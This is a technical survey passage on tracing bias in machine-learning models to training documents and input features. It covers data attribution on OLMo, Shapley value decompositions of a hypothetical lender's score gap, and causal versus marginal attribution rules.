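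Matlin and colleagues group the documents instead, because they consider scores for single documents too noisy. They sorted 5.7 million documents from OLMo 3's training data into 576 bins, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and averaged each bin's scores for influence on four tests of reasoning and knowledge. For the test of everyday social reasoning, the most influential bin combined the topic "literature" with the format "customer support", which is hard to explain. Documents about literature and social life also helped on this test but not on the other three.

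The researchers then checked the scores with machine unlearning. They made the model forget high-scoring documents on a topic and compared the damage with that from forgetting random documents on the same topic. Forgetting the high-scoring documents did clearly more damage on only one of the four tests, social reasoning. The evidence was weak for science and mathematics knowledge, and there was no clear effect for social science knowledge. On science reasoning, forgetting the high-scoring documents did slightly less damage than forgetting random ones. The project used about 37,000 processor-hours and did not study bias.

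### Direct tests of social bias

Very few studies score a language model's training examples by how much they contribute to a gap between social groups. One clear case, though there may be others, used planted examples. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) added 150 gender-biased biographies to 10,000 short biographies labelled with the person's occupation, then trained two existing language models on the mixture. They measured the disparity as an equal opportunity gap, which is the share of male physicians the model correctly identified as physicians rather than nurses, minus the share for female physicians.

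To find the planted examples, they compared each training example's gradient with the gradient for 50 biased answers. Of the 100 highest-scoring examples, 61 were planted for one model and 67 for the other, while random selection would find about one or two. They then deleted those 100 examples and retrained each model. They repeated the procedure with Ada3, a tool that measures similarity of meaning, for comparison.

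| Training data | Gap, Llama 3 8B | Gap, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Without planted examples | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| With 150 planted examples | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| After deleting Ada3's top 100 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| After deleting the attribution method's top 100 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Deletion removed the whole effect of the planted examples for Gemma. It barely changed the gap for Llama, even though 61 of the 150 planted examples were deleted. Half of Ada3's top 100 examples were planted, yet deleting all 100 made Llama's gap much larger. Pan and colleagues suggest that this deletion also removed useful examples. But they give only one figure for each condition, and differences between training runs might explain much of these results.

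*A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (2021) describes a 2019 study in which Brunet and colleagues used influence functions to predict how removing training documents would change the bias in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words it appears near. When they removed the documents and trained again, the predictions were very accurate. This is good evidence that bias can be traced to training documents in a small model, but word embeddings are much simpler than today's language models.

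Other researchers compare training data with outputs without scoring any documents. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) counted how often 220 occupations appeared in the same sentence as male or female words in Dolma, the training data of the first OLMo model. Only 28 appeared more often with female words. The pretrained model's writing followed the same pattern across occupations and represented women even less. This correlation is consistent with the model learning the pattern from those sentences, but it cannot show which documents mattered or whether the model learned more from other clues, such as first names.

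After post-training on example answers and on comparisons between answers, the model over-represented women in most occupations, though less so in traditionally male ones. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) also found that post-training made models more likely to assume a person was female, while the earlier stereotypes about occupations remained. Scoring only the pretraining documents would miss the shift toward women.

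Stereotyped text in post-training data may also make a model fairer. Thaler and colleagues found that the rejected answers in the comparisons they examined were more skewed towards men than the accepted ones. They think this may have taught the model to avoid stereotypes. If so, an auditor who deleted every stereotyped text would also delete some of the examples that made the model fairer.

### When no small set of documents is responsible

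Suppose a training set contains a million sentences that refer to a nurse with a pronoun, 900,000 with "she" and 100,000 with "he". A model that reproduces these frequencies makes "she" nine times as likely as "he", even if every sentence is true. Deleting 1,000 of the "she" sentences reduces that to 8.99 times. Someone would have to delete 800,000 of them to make the pronouns equally likely by deletion alone, and any 800,000 would do. Each "she" sentence has the same tiny influence, so a list of the 100 most influential would be arbitrary.

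Yahia and colleagues' results suggest that many stereotypes are learned in roughly this way. The researchers measured how much more often the words in each stereotyped sentence appear together in the training data than the words in its counterpart. The models tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence more strongly when this difference was larger. The relationship appeared early in training. For one OLMo 2 model, most of the rise in bias came in the first 7% of pretraining, as the model learned basic language skills.

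Most tracing methods use gradients from the finished model, which also makes it difficult to trace what the model learned early in training. Chang and colleagues note that when a model learns a common fact early, the gradients for that fact may be very small by the end. The documents from which the model learned a common stereotype might therefore get low scores.

If a bias came mainly from one source, removing that source should reduce it. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models trained on different mixtures of data and found no such simple pattern. The score for bias about physical appearance on one collection of sentence pairs rose whenever developers left out a source from the Dolma mixture. But the comparison included only one training run per mixture. In a separate comparison of ten smaller models that differed only in their random seeds, the same score varied by 19 percentage points,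 so some of the apparent effects of the data could be due to chance.

Outside social bias, *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) similarly found that no small subset of examples was critical for a network to learn a concept. Some biases may be less diffuse. If a model was trained on only a few hundred pages about a small ethnic group, a handful of hostile ones could matter a great deal. Pan and colleagues' 150 planted biographies resemble this case much more than the million sentences about nurses, so we can infer little about common stereotypes from their success.

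For a diffuse pattern, changing many documents at once and retraining makes more sense. *Rewriting History* (2025) takes this approach to gender bias, swapping the gender of pronouns in pretraining documents that mention certain professions. But editing the text may not be enough. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), a set of edits reduced stereotypes in the training text, but the effect on the models' bias varied considerably across benchmarks.

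### Why outsiders need public training data

To score a document, an analyst needs its text and the model's parameters. Many developers publish the parameters but not the training data, and Matlin and colleagues note that this makes document-level tracing impossible. The models they list as open enough are OLMo, Pythia and those trained on the Common Pile, a public collection. Outsiders have neither the data nor the parameters for most commercial models.

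Outsiders can still measure a closed model's bias by asking it questions and counting the answers. They can also study public text that its developer may have used. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines descriptions of different groups in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. But outsiders can't connect a particular answer to a particular page without knowing which pages the developer kept, how often the model was trained on them, and what post-training it had.

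The developer could do the tracing itself and publish the result, but outsiders could not repeat it. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make. A company accused of training on prejudiced text could run several methods and publish only the result that traced the output to other documents.

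## How is a disparity divided among input features?

Feature attribution divides the disparity between two groups among the model's input features, usually using the Shapley value. It requires little more than the ability to run the trained model on chosen inputs, so people who cannot see the training data may still be able to use it.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley devised this rule in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its players. In feature attribution, the players are the n input features. A value function v assigns a number v(S) to every set of features S, which stands for the model's output, or its disparity, when only the features in S are available. Feature i then gets

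φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the difference feature i makes when it joins S. The first is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The result is therefore the feature's average contribution over all orders.

Suppose the gap in a bank's scores is 8 points with income alone, 4 with years in work alone, and 15 with both, because a bonus for applicants who do well on both adds 3 points to the gap. Income contributes 8 points if it is added first and 11 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 9.5. Years in work gets 5.5, so each feature receives half of the extra 3 points.

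According to Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, no other feature attribution method has all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the difference between v with all the features and v with none.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set get equal shares.
- Uninformativeness: a feature that never makes a difference gets zero.
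- Additivity: if v is the sum of two other value functions, each feature's share is the sum of its shares under those two.

A trained model normally can't run with a feature missing, so the analyst must choose what to substitute. A common choice is to use values from other people selected at random and average the results, which makes its own causal assumptions. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of features, since 20 features form more than a million sets.

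### Dividing a lender's gap

Suppose a lender scores applicants by adding their income, in thousands of dollars, to twice their years in work.

| | Group 1 average | Group 0 average | Difference | Weight in the score | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50 | 42 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Years in work | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Score | 62 | 50 | 12 | | 12 |

The shares follow from the Shapley formula. In a linear model, replacing a random person's value of feature i with this applicant's own value changes the average output by βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's weight, xᵢ is the applicant's value, and μᵢ is the average over all applicants. This change is the same whichever features were replaced before it, so it is also the Shapley value.

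The analyst now averages each feature's Shapley values within each group and subtracts one group's average from the other's. The overall average μᵢ cancels, which leaves βᵢ times the difference between the feature's group averages. This is 1 × 8 = 8 for income and 2 × 2 = 4 for years in work. Mougan and colleagues credit this method of comparing group averages to a 2020 workshop paper by Scott Lundberg.

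In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) divide the disparity itself among the input features. They multiply each person's output by a positive number for one group and a negative number for the other, both scaled by group size, so that the average over everyone equals the disparity. They then apply the Shapley formula to these weighted outputs.

The two methods always agree on the gap in average outputs. Multiplying a person's output by a constant multiplies that person's Shapley values by the same constant, so the average of the weighted Shapley values equals the difference between the groups' average Shapley values. The lender gets 8 and 4 with either method. The methods can differ for a disparity that is not a weighted average of outputs, such as the ratio between two approval rates.

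Begley and colleagues also divided a model's accuracy among its features. On the Adult data, marital status contributed most to accuracy and heavily to the demographic parity gap between men and women. They suggest that comparing a feature's two contributions can help a developer decide whether using it is legitimate. But a feature can raise measured accuracy by predicting errors in the labels. If the income figures in Adult include a spouse's earnings, some of marital status's contribution to accuracy comes from predicting that error.

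### Giving combinations their own share

The Shapley value splits the effect of an interaction among the features involved, which hides the interaction. Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2023) score combinations of features separately, using what they call fairness influence functions. Despite the name, these functions score features, not training examples.

One method starts from the variance of a yes-or-no decision, which is p(1 − p) when the approval rate is p. Dividing this variance by the refusal rate, 1 − p, gives p. The gap between two groups' approval rates is therefore a difference between two scaled variances, and statisticians already know how to divide a variance among single features and their combinations.

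The results need careful reading. Suppose a lender approves only people with both a high income and a long work history. Everyone in group 1 has a high income, compared with half of group 0. In both groups, half the people at each income level have a long work history. The lender therefore approves 50% of group 1 and 25% of group 0.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 | Share of the gap | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
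| Income | 0 | 8.3 | −8.3 | 25 |
| Work history | 50 | 8.3 | 41.7 | 0 |
| The combination | 0 | 8.3 | −8.3 | |
| Total | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The variance method attributes more than the whole gap to work history, even though the groups have identical work histories. This is because the method measures how much a feature makes decisions vary within each group. In group 1, everyone has a high income, so only work history makes decisions vary. The Shapley shares are better for finding where the groups differ.

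### Dividing the gap in two stages

Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, apply the Shapley value twice. In the first stage, the players are the groups themselves. For equal opportunity, v is the true positive rate (the share of people with the favourable label whom the model identifies) divided by the 50% that guessing would achieve. With two groups, the men's value is

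½ [ v(everyone) + v(men) − v(women) ],

and the women's value has the last two terms reversed. Subtracting one from the other gives v(men) − v(women), so this stage only restates the gap. The second stage divides each group's value among the features. A feature's share of the gap is its contribution to the men's value minus its contribution to the women's.

Keeping the groups separate helps when someone wants to narrow the gap. If income raises acceptance rates for both sexes but raises men's more, reducing its role narrows the gap by lowering both rates. If marital status helps men and harms women, reducing its role helps women.

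Amri-Jouidel and colleagues tested the method on the Census Income data, also called Adult, with a model that used age, years of education, weekly hours and marital status. The true positive rate was about 24 percentage points higher for men than for women. They divided this gap with the Shapley value and four other rules. One of these, the Equal Surplus value, assigns each feature the gap it produces alone and then splits the remainder equally among the features. It is much faster to compute than the Shapley value.

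| Feature | Shapley share (points) | Equal Surplus share (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 21.5 | 40.9 |
| Years of education | 3.4 | −7.6 |
| Weekly hours | 14.1 | 10.9 |
| Marital status | −14.8 | −20.1 |

Age's share nearly doubles under the second rule, although the data and the gap are the same. The education shares have opposite signs, but neither differs reliably from zero. To guard against this dependence on the rule, Amri-Jouidel and colleagues count a feature as a contributor if its effect is statistically significant under at least three of the five rules. The five results are not independent, however, because one of the other rules is the average of the Shapley and Equal Surplus values. This test also doesn't determine whether age accounts for 21 points or 41.

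Amri-Jouidel and colleagues found that marital status narrows the gap, whereas Begley and colleagues found that it widens the gap in the same dataset. The Begley study measured demographic parity, used more features and filled in missing features with other people's values, while the Amri-Jouidel study measured equal opportunity and dropped the missing features. Any of these differences might explain the reversal. An analyst who reports that marital status widens the gap therefore needs to specify which gap they measured and which method they used.

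Amri-Jouidel and colleagues then adjusted the model's outputs to equalise error rates. The gap fell to about 2 points, and no feature's share differed significantly from zero. Judging by their figures, the true positive rate rose from about 60% to 66% for women and fell from about 84% to 69% for men, so the gap narrowed mostly because results for men got worse.

### When the protected attribute scores zero

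Deck and colleagues argue that a low score for the protected attribute does not imply demographic parity. For example, the model used by the lender with the 12-point gap never receives group membership as an input, so group membership gets a share of zero even though the gap remains.

The lender could close the gap by adding 12 points to every group 0 applicant's score. The shares would then be 8 for income, 4 for years in work and −12 for group membership, which add up to zero. If scores are equally spread out in both groups, the lender would then approve both at the same rate, whatever the cut-off. A near-zero share for group membership is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for demographic parity.

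Begley and colleagues found both cases in the Adult data. They retrained a model with a penalty for letting sex affect its output, and the share for sex fell to zero. But the gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, and the old and new models agreed on more than 98% of the test cases. The shares for marital status and relationship (a field with entries such as husband and wife) had grown. A developer can move the gap from one feature to another but, because of efficiency, can't reduce the total without reducing the disparity.

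They also trained a correction that closes the gap when added to the original model's output. Because the shares are additive, each feature's share in the corrected model is its share in the original plus its share in the correction. In the corrected model, sex and relationship almost exactly offset the effects of marital status and the remaining features. Sex had a substantial share because the corrected model used it to achieve demographic parity.

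Mougan and colleagues prove that a zero score for the attribute guarantees demographic parity if the model is linear and the features are independent. They give a counterexample with dependent features. Suppose a model's output is a number x that is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. People with −1 or 1 belong to one group, and people with −2 or 2 to the other. The model does not use group membership, and learning someone's group doesn't change the best guess of their x, because the average is zero in both groups. Group membership therefore scores zero whether the analyst changes it independently of x or takes the dependence into account. But if a lender approves everyone with an output above 1.5, it approves half of the second group and nobody in the first.

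### Testing whether explanations differ between groups

Mougan and colleagues define equal treatment using all the feature scores together. Each person has a list of Shapley values, one for each feature, and a model satisfies the definition if these lists have the same distribution in both groups.

To test this, they train a second model, the inspector, to predict people's group from their lists. They measure its success by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. If the lists have the same distribution in both groups, the AUC is 0.5 on new data, apart from chance variation. If the AUC is clearly higher, the analyst can examine the inspector to see which features it used to distinguish the groups.

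Equal treatment in this sense implies demographic parity. A person's output is the sum of their Shapley values plus a constant, so if the lists have the same distribution in both groups, the outputs do too. The reverse does not hold. If group 1 averages an income of 50 and 4 years in work, and group 0 averages 46 and 6, the lender gives both an average score of 58. Income favours group 1 and years in work favours group 0, each by 4 points, so the inspector could find a difference in the Shapley values even though the average scores are equal.

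They tried the method on US census data, with an ensemble of decision trees that predicted income. For pairs of racial groups, an inspector that used the explanations had a higher AUC than one that used only the predictions. Education was the strongest sign of a person's group, and weekly hours mattered less. In a test on artificial data, one feature carried information about group but did not affect the outcome. An inspector that used the raw features gave a false positive, while the AUC of the one that used explanations stayed near 0.5.

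The test doesn't require knowing who would have repaid a loan, so *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) recommends it for checking models in use before the true outcomes are available.

A model can pass even when the groups differ, if the inspector can't detect the difference. Suppose a model subtracts one coin flip from another, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, and group 1 consists of everyone whose flips match. Each feature's scores have the same distribution in both groups, but the output is always 0 in group 1 and always 1 or −1 in group 0. Mougan and colleagues use this example to show why the features must be examined together. But the logistic regression inspector used in their experiments would miss this pattern, because any weighted sum of the two scores gives an AUC of exactly 0.5.

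A failure is also hard to interpret. The lender's formula fails the test because the groups have different incomes and work histories, but the lender applied it to everybody, which many people would call equal treatment. Mougan and colleagues illustrate their idea with blind review of scientific papers. Reviewers who didn't know where any paper came from would still fail the test if they rewarded clear writing and papers from one country were clearer on average.

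### Why correlated features can swap places

If two features carry almost the same information, retraining the model can change which one a disparity is attributed to. The bank's credit-limit records with both stated and verified income are an extreme case. Those records count income in units of $25,000 and limits in thousands of dollars. Training fixed the sum of the two income weights at 0.9, but not how that sum is split between them. An extra $25,000 of income therefore adds $900 to the predicted limit. Suppose the two income figures also agree for every new applicant, and average $50,000 in group 1 and $25,000 in group 0. The gap between the groups' average predicted limits is then $900, however the weights are split. One training run might put all the weight on stated income, so that the whole $900 is attributed to it, while another might do the same with verified income.

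Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can have all three of these properties when such swaps are possible:

- Faithful: if a feature scores higher than another in a model, it ranks higher for that model.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training could produce.
- Complete: for every two features, the ranking puts one above the other.

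The proof assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which the first scores higher and another in which the second does. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, say stated income above verified income, and a stable ranking must keep that order for every model. But verified income scores higher in some model, so the ranking is not faithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem with Lean, a program for verifying proofs.

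The premise is most plausible when the two features play the same role in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, because each is then equally likely to dominate. Correlation between the features isn't enough, because one may have a much larger effect on the outcome.

The theorem is stated for overall importance, which is never negative, but its proof uses only the order of the scores. It therefore also applies to shares of a disparity, which can have either sign, whenever retraining can reverse their order, as it can for the two income figures.

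Caraker and colleagues extend the result to audits for proxy discrimination. Suppose two features are strongly correlated and have similar true importance, but only one is a proxy for a protected attribute. An audit that flags the proxy if it ranks higher would then flag it about half the time, and audits of two separately trained models would disagree about half the time. The same problem affects the reasons that US lenders must give people they refuse. If income and debt-to-income ratio switch ranks from one training run to the next, the reason in the letter may depend on the random seed.

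Two auditors who apply the same exact method to the same trained model will get the same ranking of features, and that ranking can be faithful to the model. But it may not hold after the model is retrained, and a feature that ranks high in overall importance doesn't necessarily widen the gap.

It is also unclear how similar two features must be for the problem to arise. Caraker and colleagues report two experiments in which the features had a correlation of 0.9 and true effects that differed by 0.2. The ranking flipped 48% of the time in one experiment and never in the other.

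The theorem doesn't apply if the features are uncorrelated, or if their effects differ enough that the same feature always scores higher. It also doesn't apply if training always produces the same model or consistently favors one of the features. These last two conditions make the ranking stable by repeating what may be an arbitrary choice.

Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness instead. The bank would train many models, average each feature's scores and report a tie where the averages are too close to tell apart. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models cut the rate of reversals from 18.7% to 3.7%. The bank could also report one combined share for the two income figures, and that share would be $900 in every run.

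### What takes the place of features in a language model?

A language model has no fixed list of inputs such as income and years in work. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes bias to words in the prompt and neurons inside the model.

The first step is to find words that bring out stereotypes by putting candidate words into sentences such as "The gender of this [noun] is …" and recording the probability the model gives to each group. A word ranks highly if these probabilities are very uneven, as measured by low entropy. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the top nouns for gender included "cheerleader" and "nurturer".

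They then score the neurons that feed the model's last layer, which turns its internal numbers into probabilities for the next token. Forward attribution measures how strongly a stereotyped word makes the model favour one group. Backward attribution names the group in the prompt and measures how far the model's choice of stereotyped words differs between groups. If B is either measure of bias and aⱼ is the normal activity of neuron j, the neuron's score is

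aⱼ ∫₀¹ B′(αaⱼ) dα,

where B′ is the rate at which B changes with that neuron's activity. This adds up the effect of raising the neuron from zero to its normal level. Because the formula changes only one neuron, the integral is simply B with the neuron at its normal level minus B with the neuron at zero.

In Shapley terms, this is the neuron's contribution when it is added last, whereas a Shapley value would average its contribution over every order in which the neurons could be added. The neuron scores therefore don't have to add up to the model's total bias and can't be read as percentages of it. If two neurons have the same effect and either alone is enough to produce it, both can score zero.

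To reduce bias, Lin and colleagues hold the highest-scoring neurons at a constant value. The table shows some of the results for Llama 3.1.

| Test | Unedited | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the stereotyped option in gender examples (ideal 50%) | 77.3% | 68.8% | 69.8% |
| Gap between stereotyped and opposite choices of pronoun | 25.3 points | 5.1 points | 1.0 point |
| Correctly answers "unknown" when the text doesn't settle the question | 54.5% | 66.5% | 74.5% |
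| Answers correctly when the text does settle it | 91.2% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

The edits reduced bias on all three kinds of test but lowered accuracy by about two points on questions with a clear answer. Lin and colleagues also edited the same number of randomly chosen neurons, 50 times for each kind of bias, which generally reduced bias less than editing the neurons chosen by forward attribution. The scores therefore identify neurons that affect the output.

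These neurons come just before the output, so they may only pass on a stereotype that formed in earlier layers. Holding them constant would block the stereotype either way, so doing this gives weaker evidence about where the bias arises. A neuron is also much harder to judge than an ordinary feature. People can argue about whether a lender should count years in work, but a neuron's score gives them no comparable reason to accept or reject its use.

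## What causal assumptions does a feature's share depend on?

A feature's Shapley value depends on what the analyst substitutes for missing features. The usual choices can give the feature quite different shares of the same disparity, because they rest on different assumptions about how the features are related.

### Two ways to leave a feature out

Let f be the model, x one applicant's features, and S the features that the analyst treats as known. Two value functions are common:

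- Marginal: v(S) is the average output when the features in S keep this applicant's values and the other features come from applicants picked at random.
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the average output among applicants who share the known values.

Suppose the analyst knows only that an applicant has worked for 20 years. The marginal rule fills in the income of a random applicant, who may have started work last month. The conditional rule fills in the incomes of other people who have worked for 20 years. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the rules agree only when the features are independent. (Many papers call the marginal rule "interventional", because the analyst sets the inputs from outside.)

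At the lender with the 12-point gap, Group 1's average income is $8,000 higher and its average time in work is 2 years longer. Each $1,000 of income adds one point and each year in work adds two, so the marginal shares are 8 points for income and 4 for years in work, as before.

The conditional rule also requires information about how the two features vary together. Suppose the groups are the same size, and within each group, years in work have a standard deviation of 2, income has a standard deviation of $8,000, and their correlation is 0.5. Straight lines fitted to all the applicants then predict $2,400 more income for each extra year in work, and 0.15 more years in work for each extra $1,000 of income.

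If the analyst introduces years first, group 1's two extra years add 4 points directly and another 4.8 through the higher income they predict, so years get 8.8 points and income gets the remaining 3.2. If the analyst introduces income first, income gets 10.4 and years get 1.6. Averaging the two orders gives 6.8 for income and 5.2 for years.

### The case for marginal shares

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* explains that SHAP's creators defined the scores in this popular Shapley value package by the conditional rule but estimated them with the marginal rule, which is easier to compute. Other researchers then tried to make the estimates match the conditional definition more closely. The paper argues that this was a mistake because the marginal rule was already the right one.

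Its main example is a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1, which are equal in every record. The output equals the first input. For a lender, the first input could record whether an applicant lives in the north of a city, and the second whether the applicant belongs to group 1, where all of group 1 lives in the north and all of group 0 in the south. Half the applicants live in the north, so the average output is ½, and a northerner's output is 1.

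Under the conditional rule, knowing either address or group membership is enough to determine the output, so each feature gets ¼. Group membership gets half the credit even though the model never uses it. Under the marginal rule, group membership gets zero and address gets the full ½.

The conditional result is consistent with the Shapley rules, which give zero to a feature that never changes v. Learning someone's group changes v under the conditional rule, even though changing the group field would not change the model's output.

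The paper's causal argument separates a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. Changing the number in one field leaves the other fields as they were, so under the marginal rule the other inputs should keep their usual distribution. The only causal knowledge an analyst needs to apply this rule is that the program's inputs cause its output. The analyst doesn't have to know whether work history affects income in the real world.

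This is a good argument if the question is which inputs the model uses. It is less helpful for finding discrimination, because group membership gets no share even though the model in the divided city approves only members of group 1.

### What marginal shares leave out

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, object that marginal shares can show only direct effects. In their example, a model that predicts bicycle rentals uses the temperature and ignores the season. Marginal shares explain its predictions for two 13°C days identically, even though one is in autumn, when 13°C is cool, and the other is in winter, when it is warm. Season gets a share of zero, although it affects the prediction through temperature.

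They propose a third value function,

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

Here the intervention happens in the world, so its effects on other features count too. For example, changing the season would change the temperature, but heating the air would not change the season. A feature that the model ignores can therefore get a share, but only if it affects a feature that the model uses.

To compare the rules, Heskes and colleagues constructed four causal structures for two features, all with the same statistics. In the first, the first feature affects the second. In the second, the second feature affects the first. In the third, a hidden cause affects both, and in the fourth, each affects the other. The model uses only the second feature. Each feature's marginal share is the same in all four structures, and so is its usual conditional share. The first feature gets a nonzero causal share only in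 the two structures where it affects the second.

The analyst still has to decide how to divide the credit for an indirect effect. The usual Shapley formula averages over all orders, which splits the credit for season's indirect effect equally between season and temperature. An earlier method, asymmetric Shapley values, uses only the orders in which causes come before their effects, so season gets all the credit. Heskes and colleagues think the better choice may depend on the context, since people often blame the root cause when one event leads to another.

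A weakness of the causes-first method is that adding a causal arrow of zero strength can change the features' shares. For example, a model might output 1 when two coin flips differ and 0 when they match. If the flips differ, the output is ½ above average and each flip gets a share of ¼. If the analyst then draws an arrow of zero strength from the first flip to the second, the first flip's share falls to 0 and the second's rises to ½, even though the coins and the model haven't changed.

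The three value functions answer different questions about an applicant:

- Marginal: how would the output change if someone altered this entry on the form and left the other entries alone?
- Conditional: how would our best guess of the output change if we learned this entry?
- Causal: how would the output change if this fact about the person's life had been different, along with whatever follows from it?

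A bank checking its software needs to answer the marginal question. People who ask why the groups score differently are usually asking the causal question, which can't be answered from a chart of marginal shares.

### Problems with both standard rules

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) criticises both standard rules and calls the choice between them a catch-22.

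The conditional rule takes a lot of extra modelling because it requires a separate prediction of the missing features for every possible set of known ones. Errors in those predictions affect the shares even if the model under examination is very simple. The shares also depend on which columns the analyst includes. Suppose the lender's files record work history in months as well as years. The scoring formula and everyone's score stay the same, but under the conditional rule income's share falls from 6.8 to 5.6 points, while years and months get 3.2 each. Kumar and colleagues point out that if an innocent-looking feature matches a protected attribute perfectly, two fairness auditors could get different results from the same model because one of them left that feature out.

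The marginal rule has a different problem. It creates combinations of features that no real person could have. If an analyst replaces work history at random, the model may have to score a 20-year-old with 30 years in work. This is harmless for the lender's formula, which treats every combination the same way. A more flexible model has no training data on such people, so its output for them could be almost anything, and that output still goes into the shares.

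Someone can deliberately exploit explanation software that tests a model on artificial combinations of feature values. Kumar and colleagues describe 2020 work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on realistic data but behaved differently on the artificial combinations, so the explanations made the models look fair.

Some researchers still value the conditional rule for crediting features the model doesn't use, because this can expose redlining, the practice of denying services to districts where a minority lives. In the divided city, the rule would attribute half the gap to group membership, which would alert an auditor. But it would also give a share to any other correlated feature, including one that has no effect on anything.

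Causal value functions avoid that error but need a causal graph. The causes-first method's results are very sensitive to what the analyst already knows, which Kumar and colleagues consider a significant limitation.

### Two graphs for the same lender

The lender's 12 points show how sensitive they can be. Suppose first that experience raises pay, and each year in work adds 2 to income. Group 1's two extra years then explain 4 of its 8 extra points of income. The other 4 must come from something else about group membership, such as employers paying group 0 less for the same experience. To find how much of the gap travels along a path, we multiply the strengths of its arrows:

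- group → years → score: 2 × 2 = 4
- group → years → income → score: 2 × 2 × 1 = 4
- group → income → score: 4 × 1 = 4

Now suppose that pay affects how long people stay in work. Parents on low pay might leave their jobs because childcare costs more than they earn. Each extra thousand dollars of income adds 0.125 years in work, so group 1's extra income explains one of its two extra years:

- group → income → score: 8 × 1 = 8
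- group → income → years → score: 8 × 0.125 × 2 = 2
- group → years → score: 1 × 2 = 2

If we credit each path to the first feature on it, years in work account for 8 points and income for 4 under the first graph. Under the second, years in work account for 2 and income for 10.

The marginal and causal rules differ only in how they credit the one path in each graph that passes through both features. The marginal rule credits it to the last feature before the score, the causes-first method credits it to the first feature, and averaging over all orders splits the credit equally between the two.

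The table adds a third graph, in which neither feature affects the other. Their correlation within each group comes from a hidden common cause, such as living near better employers. Each cell gives the share for income, then the share for years in work.

| Value function | Years raise income | Income raises years | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 8 and 4 | 8 and 4 | 8 and 4 |
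| Conditional | 6.8 and 5.2 | 6.8 and 5.2 | 6.8 and 5.2 |
| Causal, all orders | 6 and 6 | 9 and 3 | 8 and 4 |
| Causal, causes first | 4 and 8 | 10 and 2 | 8 and 4 |

The marginal and conditional shares don't depend on the causal graph. This makes them easier to compute, but it also means they can't be used to tell which graph is true, which matters to anyone who wants to change conditions outside the bank. Suppose a jobs programme gave group 0 the two years of work it lacks. The gap would shrink by 8 points if experience raises pay, but by only 4 if pay affects experience instead.

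### Why more data would not settle it

Both graphs give the same group averages and the same relationship between years and income within each group. Under the first, the covariance is the effect of a year on income times the variance of years, 2 × 4 = 8. Under the second, it is the effect of income on years times the variance of income, 0.125 × 64 = 8. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of 0.5 in both cases. If the remaining variation follows a normal distribution, each combination of group, income and years is as likely under one graph as under the other, so collecting more files would not help the lender tell which graph is correct.

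Programs that infer causal graphs often look for variables that become independent once others are known. Neither of the lender's graphs implies any independence of this kind, so this test cannot distinguish them. An analyst can sometimes recover the direction of an arrow by further assuming that the effects are perfectly linear and the variation is not normally distributed.

Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, make a similar point with rain and slippery pavements. A graph in which slippery pavements cause rain can work well for predicting one from the other, but we reject it because of what we already know about weather. They warn that causal assumptions are often impossible to test with the data at hand, and sometimes with any data.

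The lender would have to look outside the application forms for useful evidence. Dated employment records could show whether low pay tended to come before people left work, and a rise in the minimum wage could show whether higher pay kept them in work. Both effects might be real, in which case neither graph is right.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

A less ambitious approach divides the gap by type of mechanism instead of by feature. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a division that Zhang and Bareinboim introduced in 2018. It separates the direct effect of the protected attribute, the indirect effect through variables the attribute influences (mediators), and the spurious effect from variables merely associated with the attribute.

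Let Y(a, b) be the score a person would get if group membership were a, except that the mediators took the values they would have had in group b. The three effects are

direct = E[Y(1, 0) | A = 0] − E[Y(0, 0) | A = 0]

indirect = E[Y(1, 1) | A = 0] − E[Y(1, 0) | A = 0]

spurious = E[Y(1, 1) | A = 1] − E[Y(1, 1) | A = 0]

When we add them up, everything cancels except the average actual score in group 1 minus the average actual score in group 0, which is the gap. (Plečko and Bareinboim measure the indirect and spurious effects in the opposite direction and subtract them, which gives the same total.)

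Suppose experience raises pay among the lender's applicants, and group 1 is a year older on average because of when its families moved to the city. Being in group 1 doesn't make anyone older. If each year of age adds a year of experience, age explains one of group 1's two extra years.

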